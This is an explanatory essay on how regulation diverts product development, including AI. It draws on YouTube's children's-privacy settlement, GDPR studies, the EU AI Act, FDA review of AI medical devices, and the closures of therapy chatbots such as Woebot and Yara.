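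Children's channels in the education category cut their output about as much as other children's channels did, so the loss extended beyond toy reviews and cartoons. The fall in views suggests that children did not find enough videos in that part of YouTube to replace the missing ones. Whether they were worse off depends on what they did instead, which the study could not observe, and on how much the added privacy was worth.

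### When a rule reduces revenue

Lost advertising revenue was probably the main cause of these changes. Some creators who tried turning off personalised ads before the deadline saw their ad prices fall by 60–90%, and one who shared records with the researchers had a 73% drop after the settlement. Paperwork can't explain the changes, since creators had to do little more than label their videos.

A fall in R has the same effect on the decision to build as an equal rise in C. If a rule costs C and also reduces the return by L, a developer goes ahead only if R − L is at least F + C, which means R must be at least F + C + L. Losing $50,000 in advertising revenue therefore affects the decision as much as paying another $50,000 for an audit.

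But unlike a fixed cost, lost advertising revenue usually grows with the size of the audience. Suppose a studio can make either a children's series with a return of 5 or a series for teenagers with a return of 3, and each costs 1 to produce. It prefers the children's series, for a profit of 4 instead of 2. If the children's series loses 60% of its return, its profit falls to 1 and the studio switches. A fixed compliance cost would have to exceed 2, twice the production budget, to cause the same switch. A small channel with a return of 1.5 would lose only 0.9, but that would make it unprofitable.

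Lost revenue can therefore divert even successful producers that would easily absorb a fixed cost. The results for mixed channels fit this reasoning. The largest quarter of these channels reduced the children's share of their videos by 11.7 percentage points and the smallest quarter by 4.8, even though the smallest cut their total output more deeply.

Small channels may also have lost more viewers than large ones, because personalised recommendations help people find obscure videos. Views of the largest quarter of channels showed no clear change. YouTube removed personalised ads and recommendations at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this study. YouTube may also have gone further than COPPA required, in which case some of the damage came from how it complied.

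Output fell much less than ad prices. Some creators also earned money from merchandise, subscriptions or sponsors. Any income from YouTube Kids was unaffected because that separate service had never used personalised ads. Creators saved money by reusing old material.

### Costs and profits across the economy

Studies of ordinary firms find much smaller average effects from the GDPR. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American firms. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of using data by 22%. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing,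 0.2% in services and 0.6% in software. The cost of data rose less for larger firms.

Those figures cover only variable costs. They leave out any effect on innovation and the fixed cost of legal advice or new systems. That fixed cost matters more to whether a small product gets built.

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, come closer to measuring that cost. They compared companies outside the EU by how much their industries sold to European consumers. Across all industries, they found no significant effect on profits. Among technology companies, profits fell by 2.1% in the more exposed industries while sales held steady, so the cause seems to have been higher costs rather than lost customers. One-off expenses rose but operating expenses did not, and the effect on profits faded after about a year. A fixed cost of setting up new systems would produce roughly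 this pattern, though they caution that the link may not be causal.

Frey and Presidente found larger losses among smaller companies when they measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales. Their data consist of companies with patents and over-represent large, old and productive ones. A hobbyist with one free app would rarely appear in such data, and closing that app would barely affect an industry's profits. The modest average effects are therefore compatible with the loss of many small products.

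Johnson reports a study in which the number of venture deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% after the GDPR, compared with the United States. The drop was largest for young companies, those that relied on data or sold to consumers, and those in health care and finance. Because the GDPR gives health data extra protection, it may have diverted investment from a field with high social value. But deal counts don't show which products went unbuilt, and some of the investment may have moved to the United States, which would exaggerate the gap.

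Weak compliance may also have kept the average effects small. Websites used fewer tracking tools from outside companies in May 2018, but the number returned to its earlier level within months, and regulators did not fine the industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this could explain why another study found no effect of the GDPR on how much content websites published. By contrast, YouTube itself switched off personalised ads on all children's videos, so creators could not keep that income by ignoring the rule.

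## What studies of AI development show so far

The GDPR and the YouTube settlement both changed what developers had to do from a known date. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so for now, studies of their effect on AI applications can only measure how companies and investors respond to rules they expect.

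Expectations about future rules can slow development or speed it up. An investor deciding in 2022 whether to fund a long project had to consider rules that would apply before it paid off, so the proposal could reduce investment immediately. But the exemption for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply gives developers a reason to launch early. Even if the rules reduce launches in the long run, launches could rise before the deadline and then fall.

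Developers also had trouble knowing what to expect. In January 2026 the EU was considering conflicting proposals on whether AI in medical devices would have to go through the Act's conformity assessment, according to Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026). HealthAI's *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (2026) concludes that the infrastructure for carrying out the Act is arriving later than the duties it is meant to support. A developer may respond to such uncertainty by waiting, and the data don't distinguish a project on hold from an abandoned one.

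### Device approvals, patents and start-ups

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for changes in AI health-care devices after the Act was announced. They used six years of data on regulatory approvals, new patent filings and venture funding for start-ups and smaller companies. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that averages in data from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, differed between EU and non-EU countries. They concluded that the announcement had not significantly changed the number of approved devices in the EU.

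The result makes a sudden collapse unlikely, but six years of data may be too few to reveal a moderate effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply to new devices the following month. A comparison of European device approvals before and after that spring therefore can't separate the effects of the two laws.

AI patenting seems to have grown faster in the EU than in the United States. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) counted applications to the European Patent Office in the classes for neural networks, machine learning and knowledge-based systems. Applications in 2021 exceeded the yearly average for 2016–2020 by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. For patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, which they treat as higher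 in quality, the increases were 127% in the EU and 105% in the United States.

These figures provide very little evidence about the Act's effects. The only year they cover after the proposal is 2021, and the proposal came more than three months into it. Companies had probably begun much of the research behind that year's patents before the year started. AI patenting was also already growing quickly. If European applications had grown by a steady 28% a year from 2016 to 2021, the 2021 total would have been about 97% above the 2016–2020 average. For American applications, steady growth of 23% a year would have put it about 78% above. The whole gap could therefore reflect different growth rates from before the proposal.

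Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of American, British, South Korean and Swiss figures that had previously tracked the EU's. In 2021 the real EU was 3.8 percentage points ahead of the synthetic one. But when they ran the same test on each of the 11 comparison countries, the EU's result fell in the middle of the range, so it could easily be chance. They accept that one year of data is too little to support stronger claims.

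Tomić and Dragičević also couldn't separate the Act's effects from those of the subsidies that came with it. The EU paired its AI rules with a €43 billion programme for semiconductors and billions more for digital research, and the measures of regulation and industrial policy rose almost in step, with a correlation above 0.95. Subsidies might have increased patenting while the prospect of regulation reduced it. Tomić and Dragičević say that the AI result describes the whole package, but they still conclude that regulation with industrial policy fostered innovation. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that AI research in Europe didn't shrink when the Commission proposed the Act.

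By contrast, AI start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021, according to Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups covering 2005 to 2023. The fall also appeared in several alternative versions of the comparison.

Both findings could be true, because a fixed compliance cost should discourage new companies more than established ones that can afford large patent departments. But the boom in AI companies that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also explain the start-up result. The boom centred on the United States, and if it made American entry rise faster, European entry would fall in relative terms even if no European founder had given up because of the Act. A comparison within Europe, between start-ups that planned high-risk applications and those that didn't, would avoid much of this problem.

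### Why totals miss a change in the mix

Even a perfect estimate of the Act's effect on total patents or start-ups would not reveal diversion from one kind of application to another. Patent data are particularly unhelpful because the AI patent classes describe techniques rather than applications. A patent on a better way to train a neural network looks the same whether its owner plans to score loan applicants or read X-rays.

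Tomić and Dragičević found that privacy-technology patents grew more slowly in the EU than in the United States after the GDPR, by 23% compared with 47%. Higher-quality patents, however, grew faster in the EU, by 71% compared with 44%.

A few very large deals dominate venture funding totals, so the loss of a small category of applications may barely change them. Stuart Hall's *Europe's VCs and Regulators Have More in Common Than They Think* (2026) cites a report by Crunchbase and the conference company HumanX on the first half of 2026. AI companies received 55% of European venture funding, up from about a third a year earlier, but 73% of that AI money went to 38 companies that each raised more than $100 million. If software for small groups of patients had been receiving 1% of European AI funding and lost all of it, the total would fall by 1%, and one more large deal could hide the loss.

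Breaking the total down by sector is of limited help. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (October 2026) reports that IT infrastructure appeared to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single combination of investor and country in the data. For EU member states alone, the share was only 28%. A researcher who took the 65% figure at face value might conclude that regulation had driven money out of applications and into data centres, when much of the apparent shift came from that one entry.

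Researchers need records of individual products and their purposes to detect diversion. They could compare hiring software, which is high-risk under the Act, with business software that the same companies sell for purposes not listed as high-risk, both in Europe and elsewhere. No study of the Act has made this comparison so far.

### A randomised experiment with American managers

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who hears about a rule. For *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail in August 2019. They had 1,245 responses after excluding people who weren't managers, worked at smaller businesses or hadn't paid full attention.

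Every manager first read that AI was spreading through business. A control group then read about practical challenges such as bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation, while each of the others read one of four passages about the law. All the managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from none to ten or more, and the average answer was 3.4.

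| Subject of the passage | What the managers read | Planned uses of AI, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI law | Companies would have to disclose how they build AI systems and report the effects on safety, bias and privacy | 16% fewer |
| The industry's own regulator | The approach of the FDA, the road-safety agency or the Federal Trade Commission | Somewhat fewer, but indistinguishable from no change |
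| Existing law | Liability, employment and civil-rights law already apply to AI | At least as large a fall as for the general law |
| Privacy law | California's new rules on personal data | Fewer, but clear only after adjusting for differences between managers and companies |

The experiment is good evidence that thinking about regulation makes managers more cautious about AI, but much weaker evidence about compliance costs. The passage on existing law described no new duty, yet it reduced planned adoption at least as much as the passage on a new law. The managers were probably reacting partly to a reminder that they could be sued.

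Lee and colleagues conclude that industry-specific rules deter adoption less than general ones. That may be right, but the passages managers read differed in strictness as well as specificity. Those in health care read that the FDA would examine AI products before sale, while those in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers. Combining the two groups would understate how much strict industry-specific rules deter adoption.

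Small companies (under $10 million in revenue) cut their plans the most. This fits the theory that a fixed cost is a greater burden for small companies, but many of them would have been exempt from the general law in the experiment, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have applied only to companies with at least $50 million in yearly revenue or personal data on more than a million consumers. A rule can therefore discourage companies it doesn't cover, at least until they learn that they are exempt.

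Managers who read about the general law set aside three percentage points more of their AI budget for developing a strategy, and correspondingly less for training staff and buying AI products. Reading about the law had no clear effect on the size of the budget. Reading about regulation made health care managers more likely to say they would file AI patents and retail managers less likely.

The result most relevant to diversion is that planned adoption fell in health care and retail but not in transport. If managers did as they said they would, regulation could shift the use of AI from health care and retail to transport. But only about 230 of the managers worked in transport, or about 46 for each passage and 46 in the control group, so the survey could easily have missed a real fall there.

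Most of these managers would be buying AI or using it inside their own companies, not selling it. If they buy less, the developers who supply them earn a lower private return. The stent trials had the opposite effect, making hospitals more willing to buy. This may be because doctors could see the results of those trials, while the managers only heard that there would be rules.

The team later published the experiment as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, they say that all four passages reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and increased the importance they gave to safety. They note that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The survey predates ChatGPT by three years, and managers who now use AI every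 day may react differently.

### What European developers say

Organisations in Europe have asked developers more directly through surveys, but those that ran the largest surveys had a stake in the answer. An early survey by AI Austria, Germany's KI Bundesverband and other national AI associations covered 113 start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. According to ActuIA, the organisers warned that the EU AI Act could make European AI companies less competitive and reduce investment in them. The associations represent companies that would have to comply, and start-ups worried about the Act had more reason to respond.

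ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, commissioned two surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. It reports that rules imposed in advance delay product launches, raise compliance costs and slow access to the most advanced models. A large sample doesn't correct for the way a sponsor frames the questions. "Delay" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that a company launched in Europe six months late or that it cancelled the European version.

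*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) is a smaller study with a wider range of participants. It draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They included civil-society groups and companies in banking, health care, manufacturing and other fields. Participants also saw benefits in the Act, including a trustworthy standard and one set of rules for the whole EU instead of separate national ones. A single set of rules could reduce compliance costs for a company that sells in several countries. Because the researchers chose a small number of participants for their variety, the study can help identify people's concerns but can't show how common they are.

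None of these surveys can establish how many products developers have dropped. A company that says it is considering leaving Europe may be trying to influence the law, or it may expect a burden that turns out to be light. The surveys would be more useful if they asked which products a company had cancelled, what each was for and what the company built instead.

### AI devices that have passed FDA review

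Medicine is one field where AI developers already face premarket review. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Premarket review hasn't prevented rapid growth in medical AI as a whole.

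Growth in the FDA's list of AI devices is very uneven across specialties. When the list had 1,016 entries, 772 were in radiology, 100 in cardiology and about 36 in neurology, which left roughly 108 for all other specialties combined. Radiology's share was 76% then and is 76% now, so about 450 of the roughly 600 devices added since have also been for radiology. A study of the full list to the end of 2025, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found little AI in many specialties that make up a substantial part of American medical care.

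FDA review could have contributed to this pattern. When the list had 1,016 entries, 96.5% of the devices had come through the 510(k) route, which requires a comparable product already on the market. A developer of radiology software can choose from hundreds of earlier products, but the developer of the first AI tool for a rare skin disease may have none. That developer would then need a route for new kinds of device, which only about 3% of the listed products had used. Stern's finding that the first company in a category waits longer than its followers suggests that such a route costs more. The rules would then favour fields that already have many AI devices, whatever their value to patients.

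But radiology would probably lead even without any review. Hospitals store scans digitally in a standard format, and radiologists' reports can help developers label them, which makes scans unusually convenient for training AI. Many other medical decisions depend on a conversation or a physical examination. Hospitals also buy a lot of radiology software. The list contains only products that succeeded, so it has the same weakness as the records of approved crops. Comparing it with the amount of AI research in each specialty, as Miller and Bradford did for fruit and vegetables, would help show where projects stop.

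A count by specialty is also a poor measure of social value. The FDA classifies devices by the panel that leads the review, and a radiology device may detect strokes, cancer or tuberculosis. The X-ray tool for rural clinics would be a radiology device, so it would add to the share that already looks too large. The list doesn't record patients' ages either, so it can't show how many of the devices are for children, the group for which Europe's device rules seem to have caused the best-documented shortages.

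FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* is also incomplete, because it leaves out newly authorised products until the agency publishes its summaries of the decisions. The agency has asked companies to describe in those summaries how they use AI, so that it can identify AI-enabled devices more easily.

For most AI devices, the FDA has apparently not required anything like the trials that stent makers had to run. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Companies often test imaging software on stored scans. This can be a reasonable way to check whether the software finds a tumour, but it doesn't show whether patients do better.

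Going by Lunde's count, compliance for a typical AI device probably costs well below the $24 million average from the 2010 survey of start-ups on the 510(k) route, so fewer products should be at risk of diversion. The benefit of most of the listed devices is also unknown, so if a rule removed some of them, researchers would struggle to tell whether patients had lost anything.

### Woebot and the cost of FDA authorisation

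The best-known AI product whose developer blamed regulation for its closure is Woebot, a chatbot that guided people with anxiety and other problems through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The psychologist Alison Darcy's company launched it in 2017 and didn't charge a subscription. It had been downloaded 1.5 million times by September 2023, according to *Woebot*, a profile of the company by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Accounts of its closure often give that figure as the number of users, but the number of regular users was presumably much lower.

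Woebot closed on 30 June 2025. The company gave no public reason at first, as New Atlas' *Therapy shock* noted. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that Darcy later told the health news outlet STAT that the cause was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. These had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. Approval then became even less certain because the FDA had no guidance at the time on how to test products that use large language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy says AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

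Darcy kept nine people to work on a new product that would avoid FDA regulation. This is unusually direct evidence of diversion, because the same team left a regulated product for an unregulated one and its leader said the rule was the reason.

Her explanation is probably incomplete. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* reports that the FDA had never evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's apps for adults, adolescents and new mothers, and the company had offered them for years without authorisation. It did need authorisation to market a version as a treatment for a disorder. In 2021 the FDA gave a Woebot product for postpartum depression its breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up the development and review of promising devices. The requirements therefore predated 2025 and can't by themselves explain why the app closed that year.

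Money doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle either. Woebot's company had raised $123 million, more than the $94 million that start-ups in the 2010 survey spent on average to bring a device through the FDA's strictest route. It isn't known how much of this the company had spent by 2025, but the total suggests that investors once thought the return would justify the cost. By 2025 people could discuss their problems with general chatbots, whose makers needed no FDA approval because they didn't market them as treatments. An investor deciding whether to pay for trials of Woebot had to consider how many buyers would still want it several years later. The expected return may have fallen until it no longer justified a cost that the company had long accepted.

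The loss to users is uncertain. New Atlas reports that studies found Woebot relieved symptoms of anxiety and depression when people used it as intended. It was also free, which matters most to people who can't afford a therapist. KFF Health News describes a survey in which uninsured adults reported using AI tools at about twice the rate of insured adults. Nearly 60% of the adults who had used a chatbot for their mental health did not follow up with a professional. A free app supported by good evidence could help these people a great deal and still earn its developer almost nothing. But the FDA would have required stronger evidence of benefit than Woebot had needed as a free app, and no one knows whether it would have met that standard.

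Other developers have since faced the same uncertainty. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. It made recommendations on the evidence a developer should provide before sale and on monitoring afterwards, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). In August 2026, more than a year after Woebot closed, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). Guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

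According to Moen (2026), none of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list uses generative AI to treat a mental-health condition. Moen's page, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, is on the website of a company that sells its own app. The FDA has authorised other kinds of treatment by app. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription product that treats some symptoms of schizophrenia without holding conversations. The absence of a therapy chatbot could be due to the FDA's requirements, the lack of guidance or the newness of the technology.

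Universities may produce some of the evidence that companies won't pay for. In March 2025, a Dartmouth College team published the first known randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot as the first such chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. A university doesn't need to recover the cost of a trial from sales, but someone still has to pay for authorisation and support if doctors are to prescribe the product.

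### Yara and the Illinois therapy law

Yara AI was another therapy chatbot that closed in 2025, but its co-founder Joe Braidwood gave safety as the reason. He wrote that AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" when someone in crisis turns to such a chatbot, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). The company had tried to build its chatbot on the knowledge of mental-health experts, but he concluded that even this was not enough for people with the most serious problems.

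Yara was far smaller than Woebot. It had less than $1 million in funds and users in the low thousands (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). Braidwood's explanation deserves some of the same caution as Darcy's, because a founder whose company is short of users may prefer to give safety as the reason for closing. But founders rarely call their own product dangerous, and he had little to gain from doing so.

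A researcher counting therapy chatbots would record the two closures in the same way. If the founders are right, one closure removed a tool that had helped people with anxiety and depression, while the other protected people in crisis from a tool that could have harmed them. If a regulator had required Yara to prove its app was safe before launch, the cost might have stopped the company before it had any users, and the researcher would then have counted the app as a product lost to regulation.

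Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy removed some products directly. Fortune (2025) reports that some apps, including Ash, immediately blocked users in the state. Ash showed people there a message urging them to write to their legislators. The message said the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state agency responsible, said the aim was to ensure that only licensed therapists provide therapy.

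Ash's withdrawal shows that a rule on a use can change what is available in one state very quickly. It doesn't show that developers have stopped building such products, since Ash stayed available elsewhere. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store and noted that many use "therapy" mainly as a marketing term. If regulators apply their rules based on what a company claims, some developers may keep the product and change its description. The number of products labelled as therapy would then fall by more than the number of chatbots people use for therapy.

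## Would AI safety rules divert development in the same way?

Approval costs were a heavy burden on specialty crops, rare-disease drugs and children's heart devices because developers paid them again for each product, they hardly varied with sales, and they were large compared with what the product could earn. Some of these low-earning products were also very valuable to the people who needed them. The table compares approval with the two main kinds of AI rule, using cost estimates from earlier sections.

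| | Approval of medical devices | EU rules on high-risk uses | Rules on model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cost fixed? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
| What does the developer pay for? | Each device | Each AI system, plus one quality system per company | Each model, plus company-wide procedures |
| How large is it? | $24–75 million for a typical start-up | €18,700–29,277 per system, or up to €401,450 for a company's first product | $107,000–281,000 in the first year, under an early version of New York's law |
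| Does it affect low-return products of high value? | Yes | Some of them | Only through the models they use |

### The cost of a high-risk use

Outside assessors' fees vary with company size, so the cost isn't perfectly fixed. BSI (2025), a British certification body, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality system under the AI Act, and the number of days depends partly on how many employees, sites and AI systems the company has. Companies with fewer than ten employees can also run a simplified quality system (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). But none of this depends on sales, so two start-ups of the same size would pay about the same even if one sold to every bank in Europe and the other to a dozen clinics.

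Developers of high-risk AI face less risk of rejection than drug companies do. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't rely on a public authority to evaluate and authorise these systems. Most developers of listed uses will assess their own products, so they won't have to wait for a regulator to do it. In the earlier worked example, a one-in-three chance of rejection raised the return an application needed from 1.4 to 2.1. Self-assessment would leave it at 1.4, although a developer that misjudged its product could still be fined. The X-ray tool benefits less, because device law already requires an outside body to assess it.

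The costs are also far smaller than for drugs and devices. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes an estimate of €23,850–40,400 for certain high-risk systems to the European Commission, close to the 2021 study's €29,277. At a 20% margin, a product would need sales of €202,000 to cover the upper figure, whereas a start-up's device on the 510(k) route would need $120 million. A cost of this size threatens only very small products, unless the developer also has to set up its first quality system or pay for a clinical study.

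### Which high-risk uses earn little

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples of what falls inside and outside the high-risk class. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and won't be binding even when final. They are still useful for judging which developers will have to pay compliance costs.

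| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Admissions, scholarship eligibility, final grades, special-education placement | Tutoring systems, language apps, learning aids for pupils with dyslexia |
| Work | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Optional tips telling couriers where demand is high |
| Credit | Consumer loans, mortgages, social microcredit | Premium credit cards, travel loans, loans to companies |
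| Public services | Eligibility for benefits, priority for social housing, home-care hours | Matching people with support services and pre-filling their applications |
| Emergencies | Ranking emergency calls, mental-health crisis triage | Transcribing calls, forecasting floods, training responders |

Hiring software is a good example of a profitable use whose harms may justify the cost of compliance. Employers buy it, but its mistakes hurt rejected applicants, who can't switch to a better product. The Commission says such systems may also repeat past discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities. One product can screen applicants for thousands of jobs, so checking it thoroughly costs very little per person. Much the same is true of software that banks use for consumer lending or that insurers use to price health cover.

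The credit rules are more troubling. They classify scoring borrowers for social microcredit (small loans to people whom banks might turn away) as high-risk, but not scoring customers for premium credit cards. A specialist developer could therefore avoid the compliance cost by switching from poor borrowers to rich ones. The Commission has a good reason for the distinction, because wrongly refusing someone a basic loan does more damage than wrongly refusing them a premium card. But the lenders that serve the borrowers most in need of protection can least afford to pay for it. The problem is probably limited to small lenders and their suppliers, since a bank that uses one system for all its loans needs only one assessment.

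In education, most of the valuable products with small markets escape the high-risk duties. A learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk if schools use it only to support learning, but it becomes high-risk if it also produces reports that teachers use to decide grades. A small developer might therefore leave the reports out. Similarly, in health screening, software that identifies people who need preventive care can stay outside the high-risk class, but software that also checks whether they are eligible for a mammogram can't. These boundaries are likely to change what a product does more often than they stop it from being built.

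The risk of diversion is greatest in specialised public services. Software that places children in special education or allocates home-care hours has few buyers, many with tight budgets. It could be worth far more to families than an authority would pay. It could also do serious harm, since a wrong placement might hold a child back for years. Because these products earn little, the cost of a check is a concern, but the potential for harm means they should still be checked.

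Developers can claim an exemption for modest tasks within a listed area, such as narrow procedural work, preparing a case for a human decision, improving work that a person has finished, and looking for patterns in past decisions. The Commission would exempt software that translates benefit applications or summarises medical reports for an official to review. A developer can't get an exemption just by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Systems that profile individuals can't be exempt either, so a school-assignment tool that uses children's home addresses and family circumstances must meet the full requirements.

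### When the model's maker pays

Rules on model developers are much less likely to make small applications unprofitable. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the developer must assign responsibility for managing systemic risk and provide the people, money and computing power to do it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes these as duties within the developer's organisation, so they don't multiply when customers build more applications. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so even a multimillion-dollar compliance programme would be a small part of the total.

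Even if Rinehart's upper estimate for New York's bill was ten times too low, a model developer with $500 million in revenue could recover the cost by raising its prices about 0.6%. A company that spends $10,000 a year on the model for its X-ray tool would pay about $56 more. The actual increase may be smaller, because a fixed cost doesn't change the most profitable price unless competitors leave the market. Safeguards that run on every request, such as misuse filters, could raise prices more because they add to the cost of each request.

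These rules could affect smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million when policymakers proposed that threshold in 2023. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost $25 million after four years. The revenue test in the American laws would still exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties, but not from the transparency report.

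Withheld features are a bigger concern than higher prices. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system will itself count as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service won't be enough if the advertising promotes them. The maker of a general chatbot therefore has a reason to discourage its use for grading, hiring and benefit decisions everywhere it describes the product, and perhaps to block those uses. It would lose little by excluding a niche use, but a small company that had planned to build on that use could lose its whole product.

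A company can also withhold a model from a whole region. In 2024, Meta kept a Llama model that could process images as well as text out of the EU. This is only weak evidence about safety rules, because Meta was also in dispute with European regulators over training AI on users' personal data. But it shows how one large company's decision can affect many small companies. A developer can usually switch to another model. The loss is greatest for those that can't, perhaps because only one model handles a minority language well.

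Compliance costs can also fall on people who adapt existing systems. The European Commission explains that under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A charity that turned an open model into a tool for deciding who gets home care could therefore have to document and test a system whose training data it had never seen. The amended Act requires suppliers to help, and its exception for open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, according to DLA Piper. The charity would have some legal support but might have little leverage over a company that simply put its model online. Marino and Lane say that verifying information about a component without direct access to it is an unsolved technical problem.

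In this last case, the new cost comes from the rule on how the model is used, even if the model's maker has met all its own duties. A law that covers only frontier developers would not impose that cost.

### When software becomes cheaper to build

AI tools are reducing the cost of writing software, F, but the compliance cost, C, may not fall as quickly. Suppose F drops from $1 million to $100,000 while C stays at $400,000. The return an application needs would fall from $1.4 million to $500,000, so more applications would be viable, even though compliance would rise from 29% of a developer's fixed costs to 80%. Applications A and B from the earlier example, with returns of $1.1 million and $1.3 million, would both be profitable.

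In the next table, halving the required return doubles the number of possible applications that can earn it. This assumption is only an illustration, since no one knows the real distribution. Costs and returns are in millions of dollars.

| Development cost | Compliance cost | Return needed | Viable without the rule | Viable with the rule | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 100 | 71 | 29% |
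| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1,000 | 294 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1,000 | 455 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 1,000 | 714 | 29% |

With cheaper software and the same compliance cost, users have 200 applications instead of 71, but the rule now prevents 800 instead of 29. The rule should be judged against the 1,000 applications users would have without it, as an opponent would argue. A supporter could point out that users are better served than before, but software would have become cheaper anyway. Most of the missing applications would be small, with an average return of about $200,000, but an application with a small return can have a large social value, as application A does.

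The other rows show what happens if compliance gets cheaper too. The middle two reduce C by 40% and 70%, the range of savings that *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) cites for compliance software in general. The paper adds that AI governance has nothing equivalent yet. Even with a 70% reduction, the rule would remove a larger share of applications than it did when software was expensive. For the share to return to 29%, compliance costs would have to fall as steeply as development costs.

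### How much compliance work AI can do

Reading and sorting rules is already very cheap. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that turned four policy documents into rules that software can apply, processing 42 million tokens (short pieces of text) for about $20. Experienced people would have needed tens of hours. In a separate test, three rules based on American health-privacy law reduced an AI assistant's violations from 34% of prompts to 5%. Despite this large improvement, a hospital could hardly accept a privacy violation in one of every 20 such prompts.

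AI can also find gaps in a company's compliance. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a team of AI agents on nine AI systems. The agents scored 0.83 on a measure that balances missed gaps against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. The researchers, who work for the travel-technology company Amadeus, see the agents as a way to reduce experts' workload while keeping people involved. A missed gap is worse than a false alarm because the developer may sell an unsafe product, believing it complies.

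*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* describes a system that collects compliance evidence automatically while a developer trains a model. The researchers tested it on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging program, much like the two products in this topic's opening example. If training produces the evidence as a by-product, each extra system should cost little to document. Commercial tools may be more expensive. *PASTA* (2026), a study of automated compliance checking, lists one platform at $170,000 a year, which is more than the development budget in the cheaper scenario above.

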